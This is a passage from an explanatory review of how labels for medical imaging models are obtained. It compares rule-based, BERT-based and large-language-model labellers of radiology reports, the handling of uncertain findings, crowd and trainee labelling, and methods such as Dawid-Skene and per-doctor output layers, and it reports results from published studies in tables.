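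*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) applied CheXpert's labeler and a second rule-based one to the reports for 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The labelers were run on the impression section, which 83% of reports had, and otherwise on the longer findings section or its equivalent. A radiologist checked 687 reports. CheXpert's rules were much worse at identifying uncertain findings in the Boston reports than in Stanford's. The F1 for uncertain pneumonia was 0.47, down from 0.82, and for uncertain atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) it was 0.40, down from 0.94. The atelectasis figure is rough because the Boston sample had only 17 uncertain cases, compared with 62 for pneumonia. The rules were probably fitted to Stanford's phrasing.

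Johnson and colleagues' label counts also show how much depends on the handling of findings that reports do not mention. About 20% of the reports have a positive label for atelectasis, 0.4% have a negative one, and roughly three quarters do not mention it. For pneumothorax, 4% are positive and 19% negative. Radiologists often write that there is no pneumothorax, but almost never that there is no atelectasis. A developer who trained only on explicit negatives would have almost none for atelectasis, so it is hard to avoid treating an unmentioned finding as absent.

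### What to do with "possible"

A developer can count uncertain mentions as positive, count them as negative or ignore them. Irvin and colleagues also tried two more complex options. In one, a model trained without the uncertain labels fills them in with its own predictions. In the other, the model learns "uncertain" as a third class. They compared the resulting image models on 200 studies. The reference standard was the majority vote of three radiologists who read the X-rays. The table gives the AUC for three of the five findings they tested.

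| Uncertain mentions | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Counted as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Counted as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Filled in by a model | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Kept as a third answer | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

The best way to treat uncertain mentions depends on how radiologists use words. Irvin and colleagues suspect that "possible atelectasis" usually describes the most likely explanation, which would explain why counting it as positive works. The phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" is very common, and the labeler marks both as uncertain, but the panel often decided that such images showed atelectasis and not consolidation. Uncertain mentions of an enlarged heart are mostly borderline cases, so ignoring them removes the most useful training examples.

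The differences are small for 200 studies, and the best and worst options differed significantly only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. Later results are also mixed. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a study of arm and hand X-rays, found no difference between counting uncertain mentions and not counting them. In *GreenRFM* (2026), which trained models on CT scans, ignoring uncertain or missing labels gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as negative gave 0.844.

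### From rules to language models

Rules for extracting labels only cover the phrasings that someone thought of. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with BERT, a language model that learns from examples. The team trained it first on labels from a rule-based program, then on a small set of reports that experts had labelled. It was significantly better than the best rule-based labeller, so it surpassed the program that supplied its first labels, though with expert help.

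Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning*, used the same method in German, with about 60,000 rule-labelled reports and 1,000 that a first-year resident had labelled by hand. Training on both worked better than training on either alone. The F1 score was 0.89 for negation and 0.61 for uncertainty, compared with 0.51 on both for the rules. The test set had only 78 reports.

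General-purpose large language models can label reports without being trained on labelled ones. In *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) compared the different generations of labeller on 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital. Two medical students had labelled the reports, and a radiologist settled their disagreements. Averaged over 13 findings, F1 was 0.69 for CheXpert's rules, 0.76 for CheXbert and 0.92 for GPT-4, which was given only written instructions. Five freely available models scored between 0.74 and 0.84. For pneumothorax, the rules scored 0.46 and GPT-4 made no mistakes.

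Hospitals often cannot send reports to an outside company, so MAPLEZ, the labeler introduced in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024), uses a language model that runs locally. It prompts the model with a series of short questions about each finding and also records the location, the severity and how probable the radiologist thought the finding was. "Stable" has its own label, separate from "uncertain", because the radiologist may have no doubt about a stable finding.

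By 2026, researchers were using newer models to correct older labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones for 24,434 chest CT reports, and radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 sampled disagreements. *Med-AR* (2026) found agreement between different language models on chest X-ray reports, with a kappa of about 0.83, but cautions that the labels have still not been validated against the images.

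Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared two ways of extracting labels from MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXpert's rules and MAPLEZ. Scored against a person's reading of the same reports, CheXpert's rules had an F1 of 0.86 and MAPLEZ had 0.94. Scored against radiologists who had looked at the X-rays, CheXpert's rules had 0.71 and MAPLEZ had 0.74. Extracting labels more accurately closed more than half of the gap to perfect agreement with the reports, but only about a tenth of the gap with the radiologists who saw the images.

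Disagreement between radiologists also explains part of the remaining gap. On 109 X-rays, the team compared MAPLEZ's labels and those of single radiologists with the majority vote of three others. MAPLEZ averaged 0.56 over four findings, and the single radiologists averaged 0.46. The radiologists who wrote the original reports may have had an advantage, since they would normally know the patient's history.

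### Whether a better labeler gives a better image model

Irvin and colleagues tested whether an image model can surpass the report labels it learned from. They compared both with the majority vote of five radiologists who read the X-rays from 500 studies. Some report labels were uncertain, so the team scored the labels twice, once counting every uncertain label as right and once counting every one as wrong. Even with every uncertain label counted as right, the report labels did no better than the model on four of the five findings, the exception being atelectasis.

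This is good evidence that a model can beat its actual labeler, but the team didn't test the differences for statistical significance. The panel also worked without patient histories or earlier X-rays, so a label could count as wrong because the reporting radiologist knew more than the panel.

In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of network on CheXpert's X-rays with labels from CheXpert's rules, from CheXbert and from VisualCheXbert, and tested the results on the same 500 studies. VisualCheXbert, described in *VisualCheXbert* (2021), is meant to produce labels that match what radiologists see on the image, which can differ from what they write in the report.

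VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.73 against the radiologists' image labels, weighted by how common each finding was. The other two scored between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on how the team counted uncertain mentions. The image model trained on VisualCheXbert's labels had a weighted AUC of 0.87, and the next best had 0.83. CheXbert extracts findings from reports more accurately than the rules do, but neither its image labels nor the image model trained on them were better.

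Two findings account for nearly all of the gain over the best model trained on the rules' labels. The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.84 for atelectasis and from 0.69 to 0.85 for a widened central chest area. For the other six findings, the differences ranged from −0.02 to +0.03. The panel saw a widened central chest area in 253 of the 500 test studies, but only 5% of CheXpert's training studies have a positive label for it. Counting every reported enlarged heart as well would raise that figure to at most 17%. Radiologists seem to leave this finding out of most reports, which would explain why a labeler that only reads the reports more accurately can't help.

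Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained an image model on labels from different labellers and tested it on four sets of X-rays that radiologists had labelled from the images. The model's AUC was 0.899 with labels from CheXpert's rules, 0.912 with CheXbert's and 0.923 with MAPLEZ's. Much of MAPLEZ's advantage came from the extra information it extracts. When the team dropped the locations, the probabilities and the separate treatment of "stable", and used simpler names for the findings, the AUC was 0.915, barely above CheXbert's. Discarding the "stable" cases gave a higher AUC than counting them as 50% likely (0.923 against 0.918), although it left fewer examples to train on.

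The German work on pneumothorax seems to show the largest effect. The team had 6,434 X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis based on both the image and the report, and trained on 4,507 of them.

| Training labels | AUC for pneumothorax | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the reports | 0.858 | 0.832–0.882 |
| Learned labeler applied to the reports | 0.939 | 0.925–0.952 |
| Radiologist's diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.918–0.949 |

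The learned labels worked as well as the manual ones, which is useful for a hospital that can label 1,000 reports but not 60,000. The poor result for the rules is harder to explain, because Wollek and colleagues report that the rules' pneumothorax labels had a sensitivity of 0.997 and a specificity of 0.991 against the radiologist's diagnoses. At those rates, about 34 of the 4,507 training labels would be wrong, fewer than 1%.

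So few errors would hardly lower an AUC by 0.08, whether they were random or not. The training itself may be responsible, as with Jang and colleagues' 2% of flipped labels. The intervals come from resampling the test images, so they don't show how much the AUC would change if the team retrained the same network. The study is better evidence that learned labels can replace manual ones for pneumothorax than that rules are much worse.

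A network trained on ChestX-ray14 reached only 0.720 on the same test, despite having about 25 times as many training X-rays. Some of that drop is probably because the training and test X-rays came from different hospitals, and some may come from what "pneumothorax" means in that collection.

### What the reports leave out

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at the X-rays themselves, taking 50 from each class of ChestX-ray14. He judged whether the labelled finding was visible and accepted the label when he was unsure. The table compares his results with the precision that Wang and colleagues had measured on reports from another collection.

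| Label | Finding visible on the X-ray | Label matches the report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 100% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | not measured |

Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, because the program matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. Among the positive pneumothorax cases, 80% had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and many no longer showed any other sign of it. Only 60% of the labels were right among cases without a drain, although pneumothorax looks like the best label in the table. Oakden-Rayner asks what a model could learn from such labels apart from the appearance of chest tubes.

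One radiologist made these judgements from images with reduced contrast, and he checked only positive labels, so the percentages don't measure missed findings. But the radiologist in Jang and colleagues' study also disagreed with about a third of the labels in this collection.

Some errors in report labels are close to random, so training largely averages them away. For example, a radiologist may type "right" for "left", dictation software may drop the word "no", or the labeler may misclassify an unusual sentence.

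Other errors depend on what the image shows, so a model can learn them. Radiologists leave out findings that don't bear on the doctor's question and, as Oakden-Rayner points out, findings the doctor already knows about. Reports on intensive-care patients, for example, often say only "no change". Suppose fluid around the lung is equally visible in new patients and intensive-care patients, but radiologists mention it 90% of the time in the first group and 30% of the time in the second. An ideal model trained on these reports would score the fluid at 0.9 in new patients and 0.3 in intensive-care patients, whom it can recognize by the tubes and wires in their X-rays. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would call the intensive-care patients healthy. In ChestX-ray14, the 7% of patients with more than ten X-rays supply 45% of the images, so repeat exams are a large part of the training data.

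Extraction mistakes can also depend on what the image shows. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues reviewed MAPLEZ's errors on pulmonary edema, they found that the missed cases included reports with phrases such as "vascular congestion" or "minimal if any". These phrases tend to describe mild edema, so the labels are likely to be wrong most often for mild cases.

The doctor's question affects which words the radiologist uses as well as what the report leaves out. A radiologist may be more likely to write "pneumonia" if the patient has a fever. Since the model can't see the fever, the effect on the labels is much like random error.

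The problem remains when radiologists label images directly while answering a clinical question. For MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, Stanford radiologists marked each exam normal or abnormal while writing their usual report. Oakden-Rayner found that these labels caught 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of worn joints. The Stanford team told him that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

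Testing a model on labels from the same reports hides all of this. The choice of reference standard can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), one model's AUC for atelectasis was 0.74 against image labels and 0.59 against labels from the findings section of the reports.

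## Taking labels from crowds, players, trainees and technicians

Labels taken from a radiology report miss any finding the radiologist left out, so some developers pay people to examine the images directly. Few developers can afford enough specialists, so they use online crowds, players of labelling games, medical students, junior doctors or technicians. These labellers answer the developer's question about every image, even when the answer doesn't matter to the patient's doctor. But they know less than specialists, and people with the same gap in their knowledge are likely to make the same mistakes.

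### Organising the work

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, collected labels through contests on an app open to anyone with an iPhone. (This is a different Duggan from the one who studied panels of chest X-ray readers.) They wanted to know which of 2,384 short ultrasound clips from 203 emergency patients showed B-lines, bright streaks running down from the lung's surface that suggest congestion.

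A developer first has to reduce the reading to a small question. The players only chose between no B-lines, separate B-lines and merged ones, without making a diagnosis. In *Machine Learning for Biomedical Applications*, Albarqouni (2017) and his team asked people to label mitoses, the dividing cells that pathologists count when they grade breast cancer. People voted on small patches around possible mitoses, but labelling whole microscope images was too big a task. Each person marked a few cells and skipped most of the difficult ones, and the team couldn't use the results.

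Instructions also affect how well people label images. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) gave different instructions for outlining surgical instruments to 156 workers at four labelling companies and 708 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Together they labelled 14,040 images. A longer text, with counterexamples and unusual cases, was no better than a brief one. Adding example pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors, where the outline missed the instrument completely, by 14% to 52% depending on the provider. The pictures did not make outlines more exact once a worker had found the instrument. They helped mostly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments.

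Instructions can also change which errors labellers share. If the instructions don't cover a case, each worker guesses, and some of the wrong guesses cancel out. If they cover it wrongly, everyone who follows them makes the same mistake. Outsiders often can't check the instructions for such mistakes, because 76% of the recent competitions that Rädsch and colleagues examined did not report them.

The next step is to identify the accurate labellers. In the ultrasound contest, six experts had labelled 195 clips for teaching the players and 198 for testing the result. The app mixed the teaching clips with unlabelled ones and showed the experts' answer after each teaching clip. A player's vote counted only if the player had matched at least 80% of the experts' answers on the last 50 teaching clips. Only 114 of the 426 players qualified. The most accurate players won cash prizes totalling $1,100,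 with no more than $25 each.

Screening can also backfire. Albarqouni's team gave its workers a quiz and hid test patches in the job, but the combined labels got worse when it kept only the votes of people who scored above 70%. Some people did well on the quiz and then voted almost at random. Albarqouni suspects that the test questions were noisier than the job. The ultrasound app kept rescoring players as they worked, which may be why its screening did better, although the task was also easier.

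The app's scoring removes careless labellers, but it can also reinforce a mistake that careful ones share. Once the leading answer for an unlabelled clip was three votes ahead, or the clip had 15 votes, the app treated the crowd's answer as correct and began using it to teach and score players. By the end, the crowd had supplied the answers for 1,991 of the 2,186 clips that players learned from. A player who noticed a sign that most others missed would have lost points for it.

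### How many votes to buy

Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

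Suppose the voters are still right 70% of the time on average, but a fifth of the images contain something harmless that looks like disease. Each voter is right 30% of the time on those images and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Voters | Majority right, no shared mistake | Majority right, shared mistake on a fifth of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
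| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 80.5% |

Adding votes can raise accuracy to nearly any level unless the labellers share a mistake. If they do, extra votes raise accuracy on ordinary images but lower it on deceptive ones, where a panel of 15 is right only 5% of the time. Overall accuracy levels off at about 81% and then falls slowly towards 80%.

The ultrasound crowd's results were closer to the right-hand column. Individual players ended up agreeing with the experts on about 80% of clips, and a majority vote of seven such players would agree on 97% if their errors were independent. Duggan, Jin and colleagues found that seven votes were enough to get close to the crowd's best result, which was only 88% even though the average test clip had 41 votes. The remaining disagreements can't be random slips by individual players. Either the players shared some misreadings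 or the experts' majority was wrong on some clips, and both are plausible, since the experts were unanimous on only about half of the test clips.

Training also removes random labelling errors, as voting does, because it averages over similar images. Mitchell and colleagues cite an example by Sheng and colleagues in which labels that were 70% accurate produced a model that was 90% accurate. A developer with a large training set may therefore do as well with one vote on each of many images as with several votes on each of fewer images. Errors left in the test labels, however, are not averaged out later.

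### Where non-experts fail

On the test clips, the crowd agreed with the experts' majority label slightly more often than the average expert did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The result varied by type of clip.

| Experts' majority answer | Test clips | Average single expert | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
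| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The crowd did well overall because most clips were healthy. When each type of clip counts equally, the crowd scored 76.1% and the average expert 78.2%. This comparison favours the experts, because each one's own vote helped to set the standard. When each expert was judged by the other five, with the same weighting, the average expert scored 71.2% and the crowd 76.9%. So the crowd's labels were about as good as a single expert's. But 18 of the crowd's 24 mistakes were on separate B-lines, which are the subtler sign and probably the one developers most need labelled well.

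The word "crowd" also understates these labelers' medical background, since more than half of the votes came from people who reported some medical experience. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company that runs the app.

In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among trainees. Five medical students, five residents and five senior radiologists outlined structures on 53 X-rays from intensive care, and a consensus of three other senior radiologists served as the reference standard. The students had first practised on 50 X-rays. They came close to the seniors on the lungs and heart, but on the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes, their average overlap with the standard was 0.52, against 0.63 for the seniors. Even the seniors' figure is low, because such patches often have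 no clear edge. All the participants knew that every patient had pneumonia, so the study doesn't show whether students would have noticed the patches unprompted.

Experience did not guarantee good work. One resident ignored the instructions for outlining the lungs and did far worse than the others, and the most experienced reader was only average on most structures. Training in the particular task seems to matter. Given the same instructions, the company workers in the surgical study had odds of a severe error about one eleventh those of the Mechanical Turk workers.

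In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), one supervised radiology trainee did all the labelling because the team considered the task unambiguous. In *The Feasibility of One-Stage Instance Segmentation for Detecting Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders* (2026), three trained non-specialists outlined mouth lesions on 1,200 photographs, and specialists returned inaccurate outlines for revision.

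### Cost and speed

The ultrasound prizes came to about 46 cents per clip, excluding the cost of running the app. Votes arrived at 12 a minute, about three times as fast as one expert working without a break, but only about a third met the quality threshold, so useful votes came in at roughly one expert's pace.

Crowd labelling saves experts' time. Six experts spent about 10 hours in total on the 393 teaching and test clips, and at that rate all 2,384 clips would have taken them about 62 hours. Duggan, Jin and colleagues suggest saving more time by sending experts only the clips on which the crowd is divided. Where at least 80% of the votes agreed, the crowd matched the experts on 96% of clips. But under this scheme experts would never see the clips on which nearly all players made the same mistake.

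### Training models on non-expert labels

The ultrasound, chest X-ray and surgical studies measured only the quality of the labels and did not train models. The studies that trained models had less encouraging results for crowds.

Albarqouni's team started with a network trained on pathologists' labels from eight patients. The network flagged about 550 possible mitoses, at least ten people voted on each, and the team retrained the network with the votes. The crowd could therefore correct false alarms but couldn't add mitoses that the network had missed. On 22 images from three other patients, a network retrained with majority votes had an F1 of 0.610 and an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.625 and 0.843 for one that used expert labels. AggNet, the team's method for estimating each labeler's reliability during training, reached 0.613 and 0.870.

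The test that showed this apparent near-parity with experts was tiny, and the team chose the best-performing stage of training for each network. On a larger test with 295 images from 11 patients, the network had an F1 of 0.303 before it was trained on any crowd votes, 0.267 after retraining with AggNet and 0.004 after retraining with majority votes. When the team trained on the crowd's votes alone, the network soon overfitted to the few patches. Albarqouni concluded that it may be impossible to hand mitosis labelling entirely to a crowd.

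*Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how much non-expert labelers improve a model. The researchers added labelers to a small team and measured, for two types of network, how much the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference improved.

| Starting team | Labelers added | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medical | Three non-medical | +5.8% | +4.7% |
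| One medical | One medical | +9.2% | +8.6% |
| Two medical | Two non-medical | +1.8% | +1.0% |
| Two medical | One medical | +6.9% | +6.3% |

Three non-medical labelers gave at most about 60% of the benefit of one medical labeler, so they would be better value only if all three together cost less than about 60% as much. They helped less once the team had two medical labelers, much as program labels lost their value in Xu and colleagues' experiments when clean labels became plentiful.

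Medical training isn't always enough for accurate labelling either. In *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, a neurologist with ten years' experience spent six months learning to label MRI reports as normal or abnormal. A text classifier trained on the neurologist's labels had an F1 score of 0.76, against 0.90 for one trained on a neuroradiologist's. The researchers suspect that the neurologist was misled by specialist phrases such as "signal drop out", which can mean small bleeds. Doctors with similar training may well make the same errors. However, the study compared only one neurologist with one neuroradiologist, and both labelled reports rather than images.

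### Brain tumour outlines from technicians

The technicians who labelled for Mitchell and colleagues had much more training than an online crowd. Their group had outlined tumours in 38,535 MRI studies. The technicians learned rules for telling brightness caused by a tumour from brightness with other causes, and an experienced supervisor who was not a neuroradiologist reviewed every outline.

The experiment used 741 scans of untreated patients, 641 for training and 100 for testing. More than one technician had outlined some of the scans. When a scan had two outlines, the researchers kept only the area that both technicians had marked, and when it had more, they took a majority vote on each point. The rule for two outlines usually shrinks the marked area and never enlarges it, so it may have given the training labels a slight shared bias towards small tumours.

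Each of the 20 neuroradiologists then judged 20 test scans, with the model's outline and the technicians' shown side by side in random order. Four of them judged each scan, for 400 comparisons in total. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with the visible tumour) to 10 (a perfect match). The median score was 8 for the model and 7 for the technicians. The averages were 7.31 and 6.97, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00007) but is only about a third of a point on a scale where 6 was "good" and 8 "very good".

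Individual scans suggest where the gain came from. On one, a technician had marked bright areas beside the brain's fluid-filled chambers, and the model left them out. Such areas typically come from disease of the small blood vessels. On another, a technician had failed to mark the bright core of the tumour. In both cases, the technicians seem to have broken their own rules, which the model could learn from the many scans where they had followed them. The model also missed large areas of tumour on one scan that the technician had found.

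The study shows that the model beat its labelers, but it can't show that the model would beat neuroradiologists, because they drew no outlines themselves. It also can't show how far the tumours really extended. These tumours spread cells into the surrounding brain, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the exact border is very difficult to determine in a living patient. If the technicians and the model both stopped at the visible edge, the neuroradiologists would have scored both outlines highly. The model's better average score also doesn't show whether its worst mistakes are more dangerous than the technicians'.

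### One operator's lapses of attention

In Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020), *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, one trained operator labelled all 2,568 T1 maps, heart scans that measure a property of the muscle and that a patient's breathing can spoil. For each of six segments of the heart muscle, the operator recorded whether movement had affected the image. The researchers split the maps into five parts and tested the network on each part in turn, always after training it on other maps. The best version agreed with the operator on 91.7% of segments.

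The network and the operator gave the same answer for all six segments on 79% of the maps. A second person rescored the other 21% without seeing either set of scores, and agreed with the network 83.0% of the time and with the operator 61.2%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a disputed map could also contain segments on which the network and the operator agreed. Zhang and colleagues blame most of the disagreements on the operator, who probably lost concentration during a long, repetitive job. Such lapses are random, so the network could learn the operator's rule without copying them.

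The researchers point out that the second person had some advantages over the operator, including far fewer maps to score and the knowledge that these were problem cases. A more serious limitation is that nobody rescored the 79% of maps on which the network and the operator agreed. Those maps would probably include any consistent misjudgement that the network copied from the operator.

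## Combining several readers and modelling each one

When several people label the same image, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Suppose three doctors grade a photograph of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Two call it mild and one calls it severe. A developer can turn their grades into training data in four ways.

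| Method | What the model learns from this photograph | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Mild" | Each image has three or more labels, the labelers are about equally skilled, and the developer needs a single answer |
| Soft label | Two thirds mild, one third severe | Nearly always, because it costs no more than a vote |
| Dawid-Skene | A probability for each grade, based on how each doctor graded other images | Each image has several labels and the labelers differ in skill |
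| One output per doctor | Three separate grades, each tied to the doctor who gave it | Each doctor has labelled many images, even if each image has few labels |

### Votes and averages

A majority vote gives the same label to a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which uses bone marrow cell classification as its example, argues that voting suppresses disagreement instead of representing it. A soft label keeps the split by training the model on the share of labelers who gave each answer.

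Training on soft labels takes no extra computation. When three doctors grade a photograph, the usual training penalty against the average of their grades equals the average of the penalties against each grade, so showing the network the photograph three times, once with each doctor's grade, would have the same effect. If each image has only one label, majority-vote labels and soft labels are identical.

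Guan and colleagues, whose digit experiment showed how much random error training can remove, also measured how much performance drops when the grades are simplified. They trained one network on all five grades of retinopathy and another only on whether the disease was at least moderate, the usual threshold for referring a patient. The five-grade network did better on that yes-or-no question, with an AUC of 0.971 compared with 0.956.

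Votes and averages ignore who gave each label, so a careless labeler counts as much as a careful one.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate labelers' skill without knowing any of the right answers in 1979. They described each labeler by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler gives each answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table contains just the labeler's sensitivity and specificity and their complements. The method works in a loop:

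1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate each labeler's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Here is one round with three labelers, A, B and C, and five scans (D means diseased and H means healthy).

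| Scan | A | B | C | First guess | Probability of disease after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | H | D | 0.69 |
| 2 | D | H | D | D | 0.69 |
| 3 | H | H | D | H | 0 |
| 4 | H | D | H | H | 0 |
| 5 | D | H | H | H | 0.53 |

The first guess is that two scans are diseased and three are healthy. Reader A called both diseased scans diseased and two of the three healthy ones healthy, so A's estimated sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 2/3. B and C each have an estimated sensitivity of 1/2 and specificity of 2/3.

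Step 3 compares how well each possible answer explains the labels. For scan 5, which only A called diseased, the calculation is:

If diseased: 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100

If healthy: 3/5 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.089

The first number in each line is how common the answer is, and the other three are the probabilities that A, B and C would give the labels they gave. The probability of disease is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.089) = 0.53, so the method narrowly overrules the majority. A second round raises the probability to 0.68. The method gives A more weight because B and C contradict each other on the other four scans, while A always agrees with one of them.

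In general, with π_k for how common answer k is and A_r(y_r | k) for the probability that labeler r gives label y_r when the truth is k,

P(truth = k) ∝ π_k × A_1(y_1 | k) × A_2(y_2 | k) × …

Five scans are far too few in practice. A's perfect sensitivity is estimated from only two scans, and that estimate alone gives scans 3 and 4 a zero probability of disease. The method also needs several labels per image. If each image has only one label, the first guess is always that label, so every labeler appears perfect.

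Multiplying the probabilities assumes that labelers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. The method also gives each labeler one confusion matrix for all images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses such a matrix to simulate dermatologists, and points out that the simulated error rates are then the same for every image with a given consensus diagnosis, however hard the image is to read.

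### One output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict the grade each doctor would give, instead of correcting the labels before training. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs, graded by 54 eye doctors, some of them trainees in their last year. Each doctor graded only some of the images. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

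In the first stage of training, all the doctors share one large network that analyses the image, and each doctor has a separate output layer that turns the analysis into five probabilities, one per grade. Each image updates only the output layers of the doctors who graded it. Thirty doctors had graded at least 1,000 images each and got their own output layers. The team pooled the others, who had graded too few images to model individually, as a 31st "doctor".

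For a new image, the simplest approach is to average the 31 predictions. The team's best version, the Weighted Doctor Net, gives each modelled doctor a weight. In the second stage of training, the team froze the network and learned only these weights. If I is the set of doctors who graded a training image, p_i is the prediction for doctor i and w_i is that doctor's weight, the combined prediction is

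Σ p_i w_i / Σ w_i, summed over the doctors not in I

For each image, the model takes a weighted average of its predictions for the doctors who did not grade that image. Training adjusts the weights to bring this average as close as possible to the average grade from the doctors who did. A doctor's weight therefore depends only on images that the doctor did not grade. A modelled doctor who is as accurate as the others but makes different mistakes tends to get more weight, because different mistakes cancel when averaged.

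The team tested the networks on 3,547 images that three retina specialists had graded by adjudication. They removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test images. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Error on five grades | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion (soft labels) | 23.83% | 79.60% |
| Labels corrected for each doctor's reliability | 23.74% | 79.97% |
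| Separate doctors, equal weights | 21.86% | 81.81% |
| Separate doctors, learned weights | 20.58% | 82.69% |
| Separate doctors, weights that vary by image | 20.63% | 82.46% |

The Weighted Doctor Net graded about 730 of the test images wrongly, compared with 845 for the network trained on the doctors' average opinions. About 60% of that improvement came from modelling the doctors separately, before any weighting. Guan and colleagues expected that image-specific weights would help more if the doctors had differed more in skill and working conditions.

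The reliability-corrected labels came from a later method related to Dawid-Skene, and they barely helped. A likely reason is that the correction uses only the grades, not the images, so it can do little for an image that few doctors have graded. A network with a separate output for each doctor can compare doctors who never graded the same image, because it learns how each one grades similar images.

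Modelling another doctor adds only about 10,000 adjustable parameters (2,048 image features for each of five grades), which is very few for a network of this kind. The main burden is collecting the data, since the developer must record who gave each label and each doctor must have labelled enough images. Guan and colleagues didn't score the doctors on the test images, so the study shows that one training method is better than another, but not that the network surpassed its labellers at grading retinopathy.

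### Confusion matrices inside the network

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, combined the two ideas. Their network predicts the true answer, then multiplies that prediction by each labeler's confusion matrix to predict the label that person would give. Training adjusts the network and the matrices together, so information about the images helps estimate the labelers' skill.

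This is difficult because several explanations fit the same labels. In the earlier example, labelers who erred 20% of the time called 74% of the scans in one group diseased and 26% in the other. Perfect labelers would produce the same percentages if those were the true rates of disease. Labelers who erred 26% of the time would also produce them if every scan in the first group was diseased and none in the second.

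Tanno and colleagues add a penalty on the trace of each labeler's confusion matrix, the sum of the entries for correct answers, which pushes training towards the explanation in which labelers make the most mistakes. This is correct if each image has a single true answer that the network can learn to recognise. The penalty overstates the labelers' errors if some scans are truly ambiguous, and Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of one true answer fails for such images.

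One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, and four simulated labelers with an average accuracy of 45%. One labeler consistently used the wrong names for the classes.

| Training method | Accuracy, all four label each image | Accuracy, one label per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (majority vote if several labels) | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| Weighted Doctor Net | 60.1% | 58.0% |
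| Dawid-Skene loop with a network inside it | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Confusion matrices, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Confusion matrices with penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

The Weighted Doctor Net did much worse than the confusion matrices here, probably because it can only average the labelers' predictions, whereas a confusion matrix can correct for a labeler who swaps the names of classes. The confusion matrices' advantage should shrink when the labelers are eye doctors who mostly disagree by one grade.

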